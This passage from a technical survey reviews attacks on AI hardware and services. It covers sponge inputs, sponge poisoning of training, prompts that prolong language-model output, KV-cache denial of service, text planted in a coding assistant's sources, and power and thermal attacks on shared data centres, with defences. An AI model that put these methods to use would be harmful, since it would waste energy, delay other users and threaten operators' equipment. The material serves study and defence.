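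Meta's records list 678 interruptions by component. The GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 155, the largest share. System cooling caused two, and the GPUs' thermal contact material and temperature sensors caused one. Together, these heat-related categories account for 0.4% of the interruptions. The records don't explain why each part failed, so heat could also have caused some of the 155 memory faults.

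Another 37 interruptions involved invalid or silently corrupted numbers. Salpekar and colleagues traced these interruptions to only seven servers, and some of the investigations took several days. Worn transistors could produce this pattern, but so could a manufacturing defect.

ByteDance records high GPU temperature as a separate type of fault. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) studied more than 1,000 of its GPUs and classified 41% of repair tickets as hardware faults, 13% as building or environmental problems, and 46% as software faults. Temperature and power readings often changed before a failure in remapping, the replacement of faulty memory with spare memory. This suggests a link between heat and memory faults, but a change in workload could also have caused both.

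Comparing GPU models does not isolate the effect of heat either. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,056 A100s and H100s at the University of Illinois. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that an H100 runs less than a third as long as an A100 between memory errors. The H100 can draw more power, but its memory is also newer and usually larger.

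Counts of servers taken out of service are even harder to interpret. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) explains that these counts include confirmed hardware failures, slow machines and machines that staff removed as a precaution. To detect deliberate wear, an operator would need to compare each GPU's faults with its temperature history and past tenants. Normal variation could still hide a small attack. IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), so an attack that added one percentage point could easily go unnoticed.

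## Inputs that make a model use more energy

The attackers in earlier sections could run their own programs, load their own circuits or take over part of a server. A remote user can only send inputs, but some inputs need far more computation than others, and an attacker can search for those that need the most. The extra computation uses energy, but it strains the hardware only if it also raises the power draw or lasts long enough to overheat a poorly cooled device.

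### Sponge examples

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced this kind of attack in *Sponge Examples*. They looked for inputs that are no larger than normal but make a model use as much energy as possible.

A language model does more work when its input text contains more tokens, which are words or word fragments. The software that prepares the text splits unfamiliar words into more tokens than familiar ones. In one example, "Athazagoraphobia" became four tokens, but a one-letter misspelling of it became seven. A translation model also runs again for every token it writes, so an input that leads to a long translation uses even more energy.

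Images usually have a fixed size, so attacks on image models try to reduce the number of zeros inside the network. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and some accelerators save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An image that produces fewer zeros makes these accelerators do more work.

To find sponge examples, the researchers generated many candidates, kept those that used the most energy and recombined them over many rounds. An attacker who knows nothing about the model can run the same search by timing its replies. The researchers measured energy on an Intel Xeon processor and a GeForce 1080 Ti, a gaming GPU with a 250 W power limit. They only simulated the accelerator that skips zeros, by counting its multiplications and memory accesses.

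The table compares sponge examples with normal text of the same length, both run on the GPU. Dividing the change in energy by the change in time gives the change in average power.

| Task | Energy | Time | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 2.2 times | 1.3 times | 66% higher |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 8.9 times | 5.5 times | 61% higher |
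| English to German, 2016 model | 27.8 times | 24.2 times | 15% higher |
| English to German, 2018 model | 30.8 times | 26.5 times | 16% higher |

The biggest increases in energy came almost entirely from longer running times. In a separate test of the 2016 translator, energy rose 41-fold and time 43-fold, so average power fell slightly, from about 113 to 108 W. Power rose more in the two tasks without a written answer, probably because the extra input tokens kept more of the GPU busy. In the pronoun task it rose from roughly 120 to 190 W, still well below the card's limit. The power figures for these runs are approximate because each run lasted only a fraction of a second.

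An attacker may not need to search for sponge examples. In the pronoun task, processing 50 random characters took 13.5 times as much energy as processing normal text, about half the increase that a sponge example caused.

The study's best-known result is a 6,000-fold delay in Microsoft's Azure translation service, which normally replied in 1 millisecond but took up to 6 seconds for a 50-character sponge example. The normal time may have been unusually short, because normal translations took at least 50 milliseconds on the researchers' own GPU and they suspected that Azure was reusing stored results. They could not measure Azure's energy use, but *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites the 6,000-fold figure as an increase in both energy and delay.

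Shumailov and colleagues also report that they sometimes pushed a GPU past its throttling temperature and even crashed its drivers. This is the most direct evidence that inputs alone can cause thermal problems, but they do not say how often it happened or whether normal inputs sent at the same rate would have done the same. They saw the GPU heat up and cool down with every task, so continuous use may have mattered more than the inputs.

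Images had far less effect. In the simulator, processing sponge images took 1% to 3% more energy than processing ordinary photographs, and on the GPU the difference was too small to distinguish from normal variation. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) found that simpler images removed about as many zeros from the network's activations as carefully optimised ones, so an attacker needs little skill to produce the small increase. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, point out that an ordinary image network performs nearly the same number of operations whatever the picture shows.

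Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked spiking neural networks, which compute only when one artificial neuron sends a pulse to another. Custom inputs multiplied the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6 on three small networks and left at least 98% of the answers unchanged. A fixed disturbance, such as a light in a camera's view, increased the number of operations by 9% to 24%. They estimated the energy from published figures for Intel's Loihi chip, and the largest increase was 13.24 millijoules per input. At ten inputs a second, that would add only 0.13 W, enough to shorten a small device's battery life but unlikely to overheat it.

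Many other attacks exploit shortcuts that make networks efficient. For instance, some networks stop early when an image is easy, and an attacker can force them to run every layer. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 input attacks besides sponge examples. In 16 of them, the attacker starts with full knowledge of a model, which a remote user of a commercial service rarely has.

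### Sponge poisoning

Sponge poisoning changes the model itself, so that every later input uses more energy. The attacker needs some control over training, for example because a company has hired him to train its model. Normal training minimises the model's prediction error, L. In the attack that Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) describe in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, the attacker minimises

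L − λE

where E is roughly the number of non-zero values inside the network and λ sets how much weight he gives to wasting energy. He has to apply the extra term to only about 5% of the training examples. The poisoned models were at most 2.4 percentage points less accurate than clean ones, and some were more accurate, so a customer who checked only accuracy would have little reason for suspicion.

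The strongest poisoning made two image classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG16, use 22% to 57% more energy. All these figures come from a simulator that Shumailov and colleagues wrote. In the worst case, skipping zeros saved 37% of the energy before the attack and less than 2% after it. A chip that skipped no zeros would have used 59% more energy than the clean model needed, so the attacker could hardly have done more. Hardware designers can calculate this limit in advance.

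Cinà and colleagues could undo much of the damage by training the model further to produce more zeros. A company that outsourced training because it lacked the computing power may be unable to do this.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, tested the attack on phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 and older Snapdragon 845 processors. When MobileNetV3, a compact image classifier, ran continuously for about 40 minutes on the newer chip, the clean model used 16% of the battery and the poisoned versions used 17% to 21%. On the older chip, battery use rose from 16% to 18% or 19%, and the power readings barely changed. The researchers concluded that the newer chip is more vulnerable because it has a more advanced accelerator.

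The power readings provide little support for this conclusion. On the newer chip, the poisoned models drew 10% to 12% more power for most of the test, but they also finished that part 9% to 13% sooner. Multiplying power by time gives them a total energy between 6% below and 2% above that of the clean model. Battery percentages on a phone are estimates too, so it is uncertain how much extra energy the attack used.

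### Prompts that prolong the answer

A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time until it produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. Newer attacks try to delay that token. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original sponge method works poorly on current language models. These models handle misspellings better and lack a step in older translation models that made extra input tokens take a lot of computation.

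Dong and colleagues used the internal calculations of 13 open models (125 million to 30 billion parameters) to design prompts that made the models' answers roughly 2 to 13 times as long as normal. On the six models that had not been further trained to follow instructions, the answers usually filled more than 90% of the permitted length, compared with 40% or less for ordinary prompts.

Attackers no longer need access to a model's internals. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that rely on the model's replies and knowledge of how it divides text into tokens. The stronger method made Microsoft's Phi-3 write, on average, 2.7 times as many tokens as fit in its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. In 46% of trials, Phi-3 was still writing when it reached the experiment's limit.

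Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, give attackers another way to lengthen the output. *Inducing Overthink* and *ThinkTrap* (2025) both describe attacks that work without access to the model's internals. ThinkTrap's tests capped every answer at 4,096 tokens, so they did not measure how long the answers could have become.

An attacker can make a model use more energy without sending the prompt himself. In *DRAINCODE* (2026), he plants text in the material that a programming assistant looks up while helping someone else. In one example, the model CodeQwen-7B wrote two correct lines of code, then kept adding unnecessary ones until it reached its output limit. The study measured the energy used by the A100 GPUs, but not by the rest of the server.

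### Attacking the queue instead of the model

A very long answer mainly delays the person who asked for it. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on an Nvidia L40S GPU. When 50% to 75% of the requests were malicious, other users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token and about 7% longer for each later token.

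Continuous batching, a method that serving software such as vLLM uses to run many requests together, largely protects other users from long requests. The software can admit a new request whenever another finishes, so short requests can start and finish while a long one is still running.

Wang, Fan and colleagues therefore attacked the server's memory. For each request, the server stores intermediate results in a KV cache so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Enough long requests can fill this cache. New requests then have to wait, and the server may delete the stored results of unfinished requests and recompute them later.

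| Model | Normal wait for the first token | Wait under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 seconds | 98 seconds |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 seconds | 5.3 seconds |

The waits were about 68 to 742 times as long as normal, and each attack cost less than a dollar at the assumed prices. But the researchers used vLLM's default settings, with no limit on each customer's share of the memory. The delays were also considerably shorter with four GPUs working together than with two, and the attack largely failed with eight.

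### Why a longer answer need not raise the power

Energy is power multiplied by time, so an attack can use many times more energy without drawing more power, by running the model for longer. A language model processes the entire prompt at once, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. It then generates one token at a time, and the GPU spends most of this time fetching data from memory, as *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains.

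*RPU* (2026) reports that an H100 used 90% of its rated power while a Llama model with 70 billion parameters read prompts. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) gives roughly 50% to 60% for H100s while a smaller Llama model wrote its answers. For a 700 W H100, this means about 630 W for reading and 385 W for writing, though the estimate is only approximate because the figures come from different models. If the GPU takes 2 seconds to read a prompt and 20 seconds to write a normal answer, an attacker who makes the answer ten times as long would raise the GPU's energy use for that request from about 9 kJ to 78 kJ at these power levels.

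| | Normal answer | Prolonged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for reading | 630 W × 2 s = 1,260 J | 630 W × 2 s = 1,260 J |
| Energy for writing | 385 W × 20 s = 7,700 J | 385 W × 200 s = 77,000 J |
| Total energy | 8,960 J | 78,260 J |
| Highest power | 630 W | 630 W |
| Average power | 407 W | 387 W |

The prolonged answer uses 8.7 times as much energy, but peak power is the same and average power is 5% lower. With the coolant temperature and thermal resistance from the first section's worked example, the chip would settle at about 58 °C while generating text and about 73 °C if it processed prompts continuously.

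Reading prompts, a normal part of the service, is therefore the heavier load for this GPU. Measurements on other Nvidia GPUs show the same pattern. *AIMeter* (2025) found that an A800's peak power was nearly 90 W higher when reading than when writing. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026), an H200 with a 600 W limit ran its main calculations at 1.5 to 1.6 GHz while reading and at about 1.83 GHz while writing.

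The difference is smaller on some other accelerators. *The xPU-athalon* reports that writing an answer takes 75% as much power as reading the prompt on SambaNova's hardware and the same amount on Cerebras's, so a longer answer would not raise peak power on either.

It can still raise average power draw if the GPU would otherwise have been idle. An idle H100 draws about 20% of its rated power, or 140 W in this example, so keeping it busy generating text would nearly triple its power draw. The chip would then run about as hot as it does when honest customers keep it busy, which its cooling should be able to handle.

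The attack on the KV cache might raise power draw more, because a server that loses its work may have to process the same text again. Wang, Fan and colleagues did not measure power, but reprocessing text should draw about as much power as processing a new prompt, so the main harm would still be delay and wasted energy.

### Where heat could still matter

Running time matters more on a phone, which usually has no fan and can absorb a short burst of heat but not shed heat at the same rate continuously. In the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 tests, the clean MobileNetV3 drew about 9.3 W during its first ten passes through the test images, which took just over three minutes. After that, it averaged 6.3 W, and each pass took 24.8 seconds instead of 19.5. Wang, Huang and colleagues attribute the change to throttling from overheating.

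The phone also throttled when it ran the clean model, so poisoning was not the cause. The poisoned versions drew between 8.3 and 9.6 W at the start, so they put little or no extra load on the phone. But the test shows that a phone can finish a short task at full speed and still overheat during a long one. A prompt that stretched a chatbot's answer from 20 seconds to ten minutes might also make a phone overheat, although these tests used only image classifiers.

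Small computers in robots and cameras could overheat if their cooling is designed for short tasks. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) studied models that run on such devices and answer questions about images. Average power was about the same for every input, so a longer answer would heat the device for longer but at about the same rate.

On accelerators that skip zeros, however, the input or the poisoned model can raise the power itself. In simulation, poisoning increased the energy per image by up to 57%. Power would rise by the same percentage if the chip took the same time per image, and by less if the extra work slowed it down. A device whose power supply and cooling were designed only for the normal number of zeros might then throttle or suffer voltage droop. None of these studies tested this on a physical chip known to skip zeros.

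### Output limits, energy cut-offs and quotas

Limiting answer length is the simplest defence against prompts that prolong the output, but it also restricts honest users who want a long report or program. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro could write about 65,000 tokens, so a limit of 4,096 would have removed most of that capacity.

An energy cut-off can also stop other kinds of high-energy input. Shumailov and colleagues suggest measuring how much energy or time normal inputs need, then returning an error for any request that goes far beyond this. This could protect a battery, but it could also reject requests from honest users whose text contains many rare words or misspellings. In a self-driving car, an error could be dangerous. The researchers say such a system must be fast enough even for the worst input and have a safe fallback, such as slowing to a stop.

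Quotas on the KV cache protect other customers more directly, because they stop any single customer from filling it. A limit on requests per account is weaker, because an attacker can open several accounts. Fair queuing, which shares the server's time among customers, removes most of the waiting, but Wang, Fan and colleagues warn that a strict version can leave people who work with long documents without enough server time. Filters that look for unnatural text catch some machine-made prompts but would miss the plain-language prompts in the researchers' attack.

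Quotas can also restrict the victim instead of the attacker. If an attacker plants text in a programming assistant's sources that makes its answers longer, the extra tokens count against the quota of the programmer who asked for help, and the programmer may also have to pay for them.

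## Attacks on the shared power and cooling of a data centre

A data centre can lose power while every server in it stays within its own limits. Operators often install equipment whose combined peak demand exceeds the power or cooling available, a practice called oversubscription. This works as long as the servers don't all peak together, but an attacker can try to make that happen. Four studies published between 2014 and 2021 developed this idea. They covered conventional servers rather than large GPU clusters, and most of their results come from simulation.

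### Selling more power than there is

Electricity from the grid passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries cover short interruptions. It then goes to power distribution units (PDUs), each of which feeds a group of racks. Circuit breakers along the way disconnect everything downstream if the current stays too high for too long. *Power Attack* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2014) gives typical capacities of 75 to 225 kW for a PDU and 6 kW for the circuit that feeds one rack.

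Suppose a rack holds ten servers, each of which draws 1 kW at its peak and 0.6 kW the rest of the time. Their peaks add up to 10 kW, but the operator has fitted an 8 kW breaker. The rack exceeds 8 kW only if at least six servers peak together. If each server peaks 20% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of this at any moment is

P = Σ C(10, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0064

where k runs from 6 to 10 and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k servers out of ten. An attacker who rents some of the servers and runs them at full power changes the odds.

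| Servers the attacker runs at full power | Chance that the rack exceeds 8 kW |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 34% |

An attacker who controls three of a rack's ten servers needs only three of the other seven to peak at the same time to overload the rack. If the attacker can tell when that happens, they can wait for it and overload the rack every time they try.

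An overloaded breaker takes time to trip, and the smaller the overload, the longer it takes. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a 25% overload tripped a breaker within two minutes. In the example, all ten servers would have to peak at the same time to cause a 25% overload, while six would cause an overload of only 5%.

Many servers are busy at the same hours, so their peaks are not independent, but they still average out better in larger groups. In Google measurements cited by Xu and colleagues, power reached 96% of the rated capacity in a rack but only 72% across the data centre. Google could therefore have added about 38% more servers without new power equipment. This would save a lot of money, as data-centre infrastructure costs $10 to $25 per watt according to *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017). *How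 to protect your data center against a power attack*, an article in the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, defends oversubscription as a basic advantage of serving many customers and argues that the only questions are how much to allow and how to manage it.

### The 2014 power attack

Xu and colleagues imagined an attacker who is an ordinary cloud customer and can run programs on many servers behind the same breaker. They tested the idea on a rack of four servers, which drew over 60% of their peak power when idle.

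Cloud operators commonly distribute work based on processor utilisation, which is a poor guide to power on these servers, just as it is on GPUs. Xu and colleagues first brought the processors to full utilisation, then switched to a program that drew more power at the same utilisation. Together, the two steps raised the rack's power by over 30%.

Customers with less control could raise a server's power by about as much. One of four virtual machines on a server raised the server's power from about 180 W to over 230 W, partly by receiving a flood of network traffic. In another test, customers who could only send requests to a shopping website raised its server's power by 30% to 40%.

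The only real outage in the study was accidental. A breaker shared by the four test servers and 12 others in the same room tripped while the researchers were running a benchmark. This shows that programs on a quarter of the servers can help to trip a real breaker. But Xu and colleagues do not report the breaker's rating or how much power the other servers were drawing, so it may already have been close to tripping.

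The larger outages were simulated, using the workload of a Google data centre in North Carolina. To trip the 150 kW breaker of one PDU, the attacker needed 231 servers at the busiest times and 445 at normal times, and the attack took about 15 minutes. Tripping the main breaker required access to every server on the site, and the attack failed when the site was quiet.

The site-wide result is also hard to trust because its inputs are inconsistent. The simulated site has 139,200 servers with an estimated peak of 240 W each, or 33 MW in total, but its main breaker is rated at 1 MW. The figures for a single PDU are more plausible because its 650 servers would draw 156 kW at peak, just over its own breaker's rating.

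At first, when a PDU failed, the simulated data centre moved its work to servers on the remaining PDUs and recovered. After four PDUs had failed, too few servers were left for the next busy period, and the site handled only about 53% of requests for 11 hours.

Moving work between servers also uses power. When Xu and colleagues moved virtual machines among three real servers, the servers' total power draw rose from 560 to 640 W and stayed above 600 W for more than 15 seconds. They warn that this would trip a 600 W breaker. Judging by the two-minute trip time they cite elsewhere, a 7% overload lasting 15 seconds probably would not trip the breaker, but it could worsen an attack already under way.

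Xu and colleagues suggest distributing work by its estimated power use, so that the most demanding requests go to different circuits, but they leave the design and testing to future work. They also suggest putting a small battery in each server to carry it through a short outage. Batteries do not help if they are already empty, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) warn in *Power Attack Defense* that oversubscription draws on a data centre's backup energy and leaves little for emergencies.

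### How capping turns an outage into a slowdown

The main protection for an oversubscribed building is a power cap that covers many servers at once. A controller monitors the load on each part of the power system and slows the servers there when the total gets too high. *Dynamo* (2016) describes such a system, which Facebook had by then used in all its data centres for three years.

Xu and colleagues thought that power capping would be too slow to stop an attack. They cite a controller for a whole data centre that needed at least six adjustments to bring the power down, each of which could take more than two minutes. A breaker could trip long before the controller had finished.

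The objection that power capping is too slow is weaker now, at least for single servers. *Power Capping of GPU Servers for Machine Learning Inference Optimization* (Ma, Subramaniyan and Wang, 2025) describes CapGPU, a controller that adjusts a server's power every 4 seconds, so six adjustments would take 24 seconds. Coordinating thousands of servers takes longer, but a cap may now take effect before a breaker trips.

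Even a fast cap has to reduce some tenant's power. If the attacker in the rack example runs three servers at full power while three honest tenants are at their peaks, the rack draws 8.4 kW and the operator has to remove 0.4 kW. If the operator applies the same limit to every server, each of the six busy ones drops from 1 kW to about 0.93 kW. Honest tenants bear half of the cut, although none of them used more than they had paid for. If all ten servers peaked, the operator would have to cut each one's power by 20%.

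The breaker stays closed and nobody loses unsaved work, which is far better than an outage. But an attacker who only wanted to slow his neighbours has succeeded, and the operator cannot easily single him out because he, like them, stayed within what he had paid for. The operator could slow background work first, as in the cloud test described in the section on shared GPUs, but an attacker could avoid that by paying for a higher-priority service.

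### Timing an attack by other tenants' hot air

In a colocation data centre, tenants rent space, power and cooling for their own servers. The operator does not control the servers, so it cannot cap their power use, and cutting off a tenant may breach a contract. Instead, contracts typically let tenants use about 80% of their rented power continuously and all of it only occasionally. An attacker who always ran at full power would risk eviction, so he has to choose when to use it.

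Islam, Ren and Wierman simulated a data centre whose operator had 200 kW of capacity but had sold 240 kW. The attacker rented six of the 48 racks and 30 kW, or 12.5% of the capacity sold. The tenants' power use came from real records, including some from Facebook and Baidu.

The attacker could not read the other tenants' meters, but some of their hot air drifted back to the front of his racks, where he had six temperature sensors. A sensor's reading is roughly

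T(sensor) = T(supply) + Σ h × P + noise

where T(supply) is the temperature of the cold air, P is the recent power of a group of servers, and h is how strongly their heat affects that sensor. Because h is much larger for nearby racks than for distant ones, warm air does not necessarily mean a high total load. An attacker who simply struck when his air was warm caught only 3.9% of the opportunities to overload the site.

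The attacker did much better with a model of the airflow and a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy readings. Although the airflow model was wrong by 20% on average, the attacker could estimate the total load to within about 3%. Much of the load hardly changes over time, which made this easier.

With these estimates, the attacker caught 54% of the opportunities to overload the site for at least five minutes, and 53% of his attempts succeeded. He used his full power no more than 10% of the time. Attacking at random as often would have caught about 10% of the opportunities.

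An overload in this study meant exceeding 200 kW, which does not always cause an outage. In a data centre with a complete second set of power equipment, an overload mainly removes the reserve. Islam and colleagues calculate that overloads lasting 5% of the time would raise the expected outages at such a site from 0.44 to 6.6 hours a year. At a site with no reserve, they would rise from 29 to 465 hours. The second estimate is probably too high, because it counts every overload of a few minutes as an outage, and a breaker can tolerate a slight overload for longer than that.

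The best defence in the simulation was to seal the aisles so that hot air could not drift back to the servers. When 99% of the hot air returned directly to the cooling units, the attacker did only slightly better than chance. Randomly varying the temperature of the cold air had little effect, because the filter could estimate that temperature too.

Sealed aisles block only one source of information about how much power other tenants are using. *Ohm's Law in Data Centers* (2018) describes another, the small voltage ripples that rapid switching inside server power supplies leaves on shared power lines. Ending oversubscription would remove the opportunity for attack, but the operator would lose the extra revenue. Islam and colleagues also suggest checking which tenant contributes most whenever the total load is high. That could expose an attacker over time, though it would also draw attention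 to honest tenants with busy periods.

### Overheating a room that is already warm

Adding servers increases the cooling a data centre needs. Many operators have further reduced their safety margin by running their rooms warmer. *Reduced Cooling Redundancy* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a saving of 2% to 5% in cooling power for each degree Celsius increase in room temperature.

The attacker rents cloud servers and runs programs that produce a lot of heat. On a real 16-core server, the exhaust air was 32 °C when one program ran at 25% utilisation and 34 °C when it ran at full utilisation. Hotter programs raised it above 38 °C.

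Gao and colleagues then simulated an air-cooled room with 1,280 servers. Attacking 20 of them, less than 2%, raised the cooling cost by about 5% to 20%, and attacking 50 raised it by 58%. So few servers can have such a large effect because the air conditioning has to cool the whole room enough to protect its hottest spot. The simulation calculates the power for cooling as

P(cooling) = P(servers) / COP

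COP = 0.0068T² + 0.0008T + 0.458

where T is the temperature of the supply air in degrees Celsius and COP, the coefficient of performance, is the heat removed per unit of electricity. At 20 °C the COP is 3.19, and at 16 °C it is 2.21. Lowering the supply air by four degrees therefore takes 44% more electricity, even if the servers produce no extra heat.

In one simulated attack, the cooling system lowered the supply air from 20 °C to its minimum of 16 °C, but the air entering some servers still exceeded the 25 °C limit. Ten servers in the hot spot had to shut down. During busy periods, an attacker needed only 30 to 50 well-placed servers, or 2% to 4% of those in the room, to cause a shutdown, but far more if the servers were assigned at random. In a larger room with 10,240 servers, an attacker filling randomly chosen racks needed 292 servers at busy times and 608 at quiet ones. In the first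 room, each extra degree of supply air temperature roughly halved the number of servers the attacker needed.

Renting 50 whole servers for an hour would have cost $92 at the Amazon price used in the study. Finding 50 in the right places would be much harder, and the attack would affect only ten servers, less than 1% of those in the room.

A cap on each server would not necessarily prevent this, because the hot spot depends on where the heat is as well as how much there is. Gao and colleagues instead tested a scheduler that avoids placing work on servers whose hot air affects many others. In simulation, it lowered the temperature at the hottest spot by more than 1 °C and kept it below the limit. However, the operator has to leave some servers less busy, and Gao and colleagues expect the method to fail against much larger attacks. Spare cooling would be more dependable, but it would reduce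 the savings from letting the room get warm.

### Heat that the power meter misses

Colocation operators usually estimate a tenant's heat output from the tenant's power meter. The estimate fails if the tenant's servers contain batteries, because a server can then store energy from the grid and release it as heat later. Manufacturers sell power supplies with built-in batteries for backup, and *Heat Behind the Meter* (Shao, Islam and Ren, 2021) examines how an attacker could misuse them.

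The simulated site was a small colocation data centre of the kind companies place close to their users. It had 40 servers, 8 kW of power capacity and 8 kW of cooling capacity. The attacker rented 0.8 kW, or 10% of the capacity, and had four servers whose batteries held 0.2 kWh in total. The table shows how much heat the attacker's servers could produce without exceeding the attacker's limit at the meter, ignoring battery losses.

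| | Power at the meter | Power from the batteries | Heat produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal full load | 0.8 kW | 0 | 0.8 kW |
| Attack | 0.8 kW | 1.0 kW | 1.8 kW |
| Recharging | 0.8 kW | −0.2 kW | 0.6 kW |

Full batteries could sustain the attack for 12 minutes and would then need an hour to recharge. The meter correctly measures the energy used over the whole cycle, but it does not show when the heat appears. The attacker therefore estimates the other tenants' load from the voltage ripples described in *Ohm's Law in Data Centers* and waits until they are busy.

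As with a chip, the rate at which a room warms depends on the excess heat and the room's heat capacity. In the simulation, 1 kW of heat beyond what the cooling could remove warmed the air entering the servers from 27 to 32 °C in less than four minutes. The heat capacity is therefore at most about 48 kJ per degree, roughly that of 40 cubic metres of air, so a small site can absorb very little excess heat. Shao and colleagues' temperature model agreed well with a test on 14 real servers in a closed room with 1.5 kW of excess heat, but they did not carry out the full attack on a working data centre.

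If the air stayed above 32 °C for two minutes, the simulated operator capped every server at 60% of its maximum power for five minutes. The attacker caused such emergencies for more than 3% of the year, or about 11 days in total. The site kept running, but honest tenants' programs responded more slowly during each emergency. The attacker lost nothing from the caps because his servers did no useful work.

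Capping could also fail completely. In a second attack, the servers drew 3 kW from larger batteries. The cap brought the metered load below 5 kW, but the battery power kept the total heat close to the 8 kW that the air conditioner could remove, so the room could barely cool. The air reached 45 °C and the site shut down.

Extra cooling is a fairly weak defence. With 10% more cooling, the attacker needed only about 0.3 kWh more battery capacity to cause the same harm, and Shao and colleagues think that would still fit inside the attacker's servers. Better measurement is cheaper and more effective. If the operator measures the airflow through a server and how much the air warms, it can calculate the server's heat output and compare it with the power meter's reading. It can also inspect servers for batteries before tenants install them. Shao and colleagues accept that an operator who did both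 would catch the attacker fairly easily.

### GPU servers, dense racks and liquid cooling

Machines with GPUs draw much more power. Eight H100s at 700 W each draw 5.6 kW, nearly as much as the 6 kW circuit that Xu and colleagues described for a whole rack in 2014. The attacker in the 2017 simulation needed 120 servers to draw 30 kW, but five or six servers with eight GPUs each would now be enough. Because a rack holds so few of these large loads, their peaks also average out less reliably.

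GPUs can also increase their power more sharply. An idle H100 can raise its power about fivefold, while the servers in the 2014 tests could not double theirs. Xu and colleagues predicted that hardware with such a wide power range would encourage operators to take more risk. In their example, a 2 kW circuit can feed 50 servers that draw 40 W each at 20% utilisation. If an attacker raises utilisation to 40%, the load doubles to 4 kW.

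The risk from attacks on shared power depends on what the GPUs do. A cluster that trains one large model may run nearly all its GPUs at high power together, so the operator has to supply almost the full sum of their peaks and an attacker can add little to the load. The fast power swings of such jobs are a separate problem. Clusters that answer users' requests have a more varied load, which makes it more attractive to oversubscribe the power supply, that is, to provide less than the sum of the peaks. Since a GPU usually draws more power when reading prompts than when writing answers, an attacker might be able to make many GPUs peak together by sending many long prompts at once, without renting a server. This is an inference from tests on single GPUs, and the attack would also depend on how the service schedules its requests.

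Capping these machines means slowing the GPUs. Ma and colleagues tested CapGPU on a server with three V100s, each running a different image classifier, and found that slowing only the main processor barely changed the total power. Their controller estimates how long a request takes with

t = t(min) × (f(max) / f)^0.91

where t(min) is the time at the highest clock speed, f(max), and f is the current speed. Lowering the clock from 1,350 to 1,000 MHz would therefore make each request take about 31% longer.

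Coordinating the processors reduces the loss. In a smaller test with one RTX 3090, running both the main processor and the GPU at moderate clock speeds gave 6.4 images per second at 415 W. Slowing only the GPU gave 5.9 at 421 W, and slowing only the main processor gave 5.3 at 406 W. CapGPU can also keep each job within its own time limit, as it did on the three V100s with a 1,000 W cap, but only while the cap leaves enough power to meet all the limits.

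These tests did not include an attacker, but one feature of CapGPU could help one. It gives higher clock speeds to the processors with the highest throughput relative to their maximum, which makes sense if one company owns all the jobs. If the GPUs served different tenants, an attacker who kept their own GPUs busy with worthless work might get a higher clock speed than an honest tenant whose requests arrive in bursts.

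Liquid cooling affects thermal attacks more than power attacks. Water carries away most of the heat, so less hot air moves between racks. That should weaken the hot spots in the 2018 study and the temperature readings that guided the attacker in 2017. But racks on the same water loop still share its cooling capacity, and a tenant who can read the temperature of the incoming water might learn something about the total load.

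Dividing the excess heat by the heat capacity also gives a rough estimate of how quickly a water loop could overheat. Suppose a loop holds 50 kg of water and serves a rack that produces 100 kW of heat. Warming one kilogram of water by 1 °C takes 4.19 kJ, so warming the whole loop by 1 °C takes about 210 kJ. These figures are illustrative and ignore the metal in the loop.

| Event | Excess heat | Time for the water to warm by 10 °C |
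|---|---|---|
| The rack produces 10 kW more than the cooling can remove | 10 kW | 3.5 minutes |
| The cooling stops but the water keeps circulating | 100 kW | 21 seconds |

If the pump stopped, the chips would heat up faster still, because only the water next to them could absorb their heat. A tenant's program cannot stop a pump, so the first row is closer to what an attacker could cause. The temperature would probably rise more slowly than that row shows, since a heat exchanger removes more heat as the water gets warmer. The GPUs' thermal protection should also slow them before they are damaged, so the likely result is again a slowdown for everyone on the loop.

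Water makes hidden heat easier to find. An operator can calculate a rack's heat from the flow of water and the rise in its temperature:

heat (kW) = flow (kg/s) × 4.19 × temperature rise (°C)

If a rack's cooling water flows at 2 kg per second and warms by 10 °C, the rack is giving off about 84 kW. A power meter that showed only 70 kW at the same time would suggest that a battery is supplying the difference or that a sensor is faulty. Where each tenant has whole racks, the operator could then slow the tenant responsible instead of everyone. Identifying the tenant does not help if all the tenants stay within their limits and those limits add up to more than the building can supply. The operator then has to slow a tenant who has broken no rule, or keep enough spare power and cooling for all of them.

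## Ordinary training jobs that wear out their own power supply

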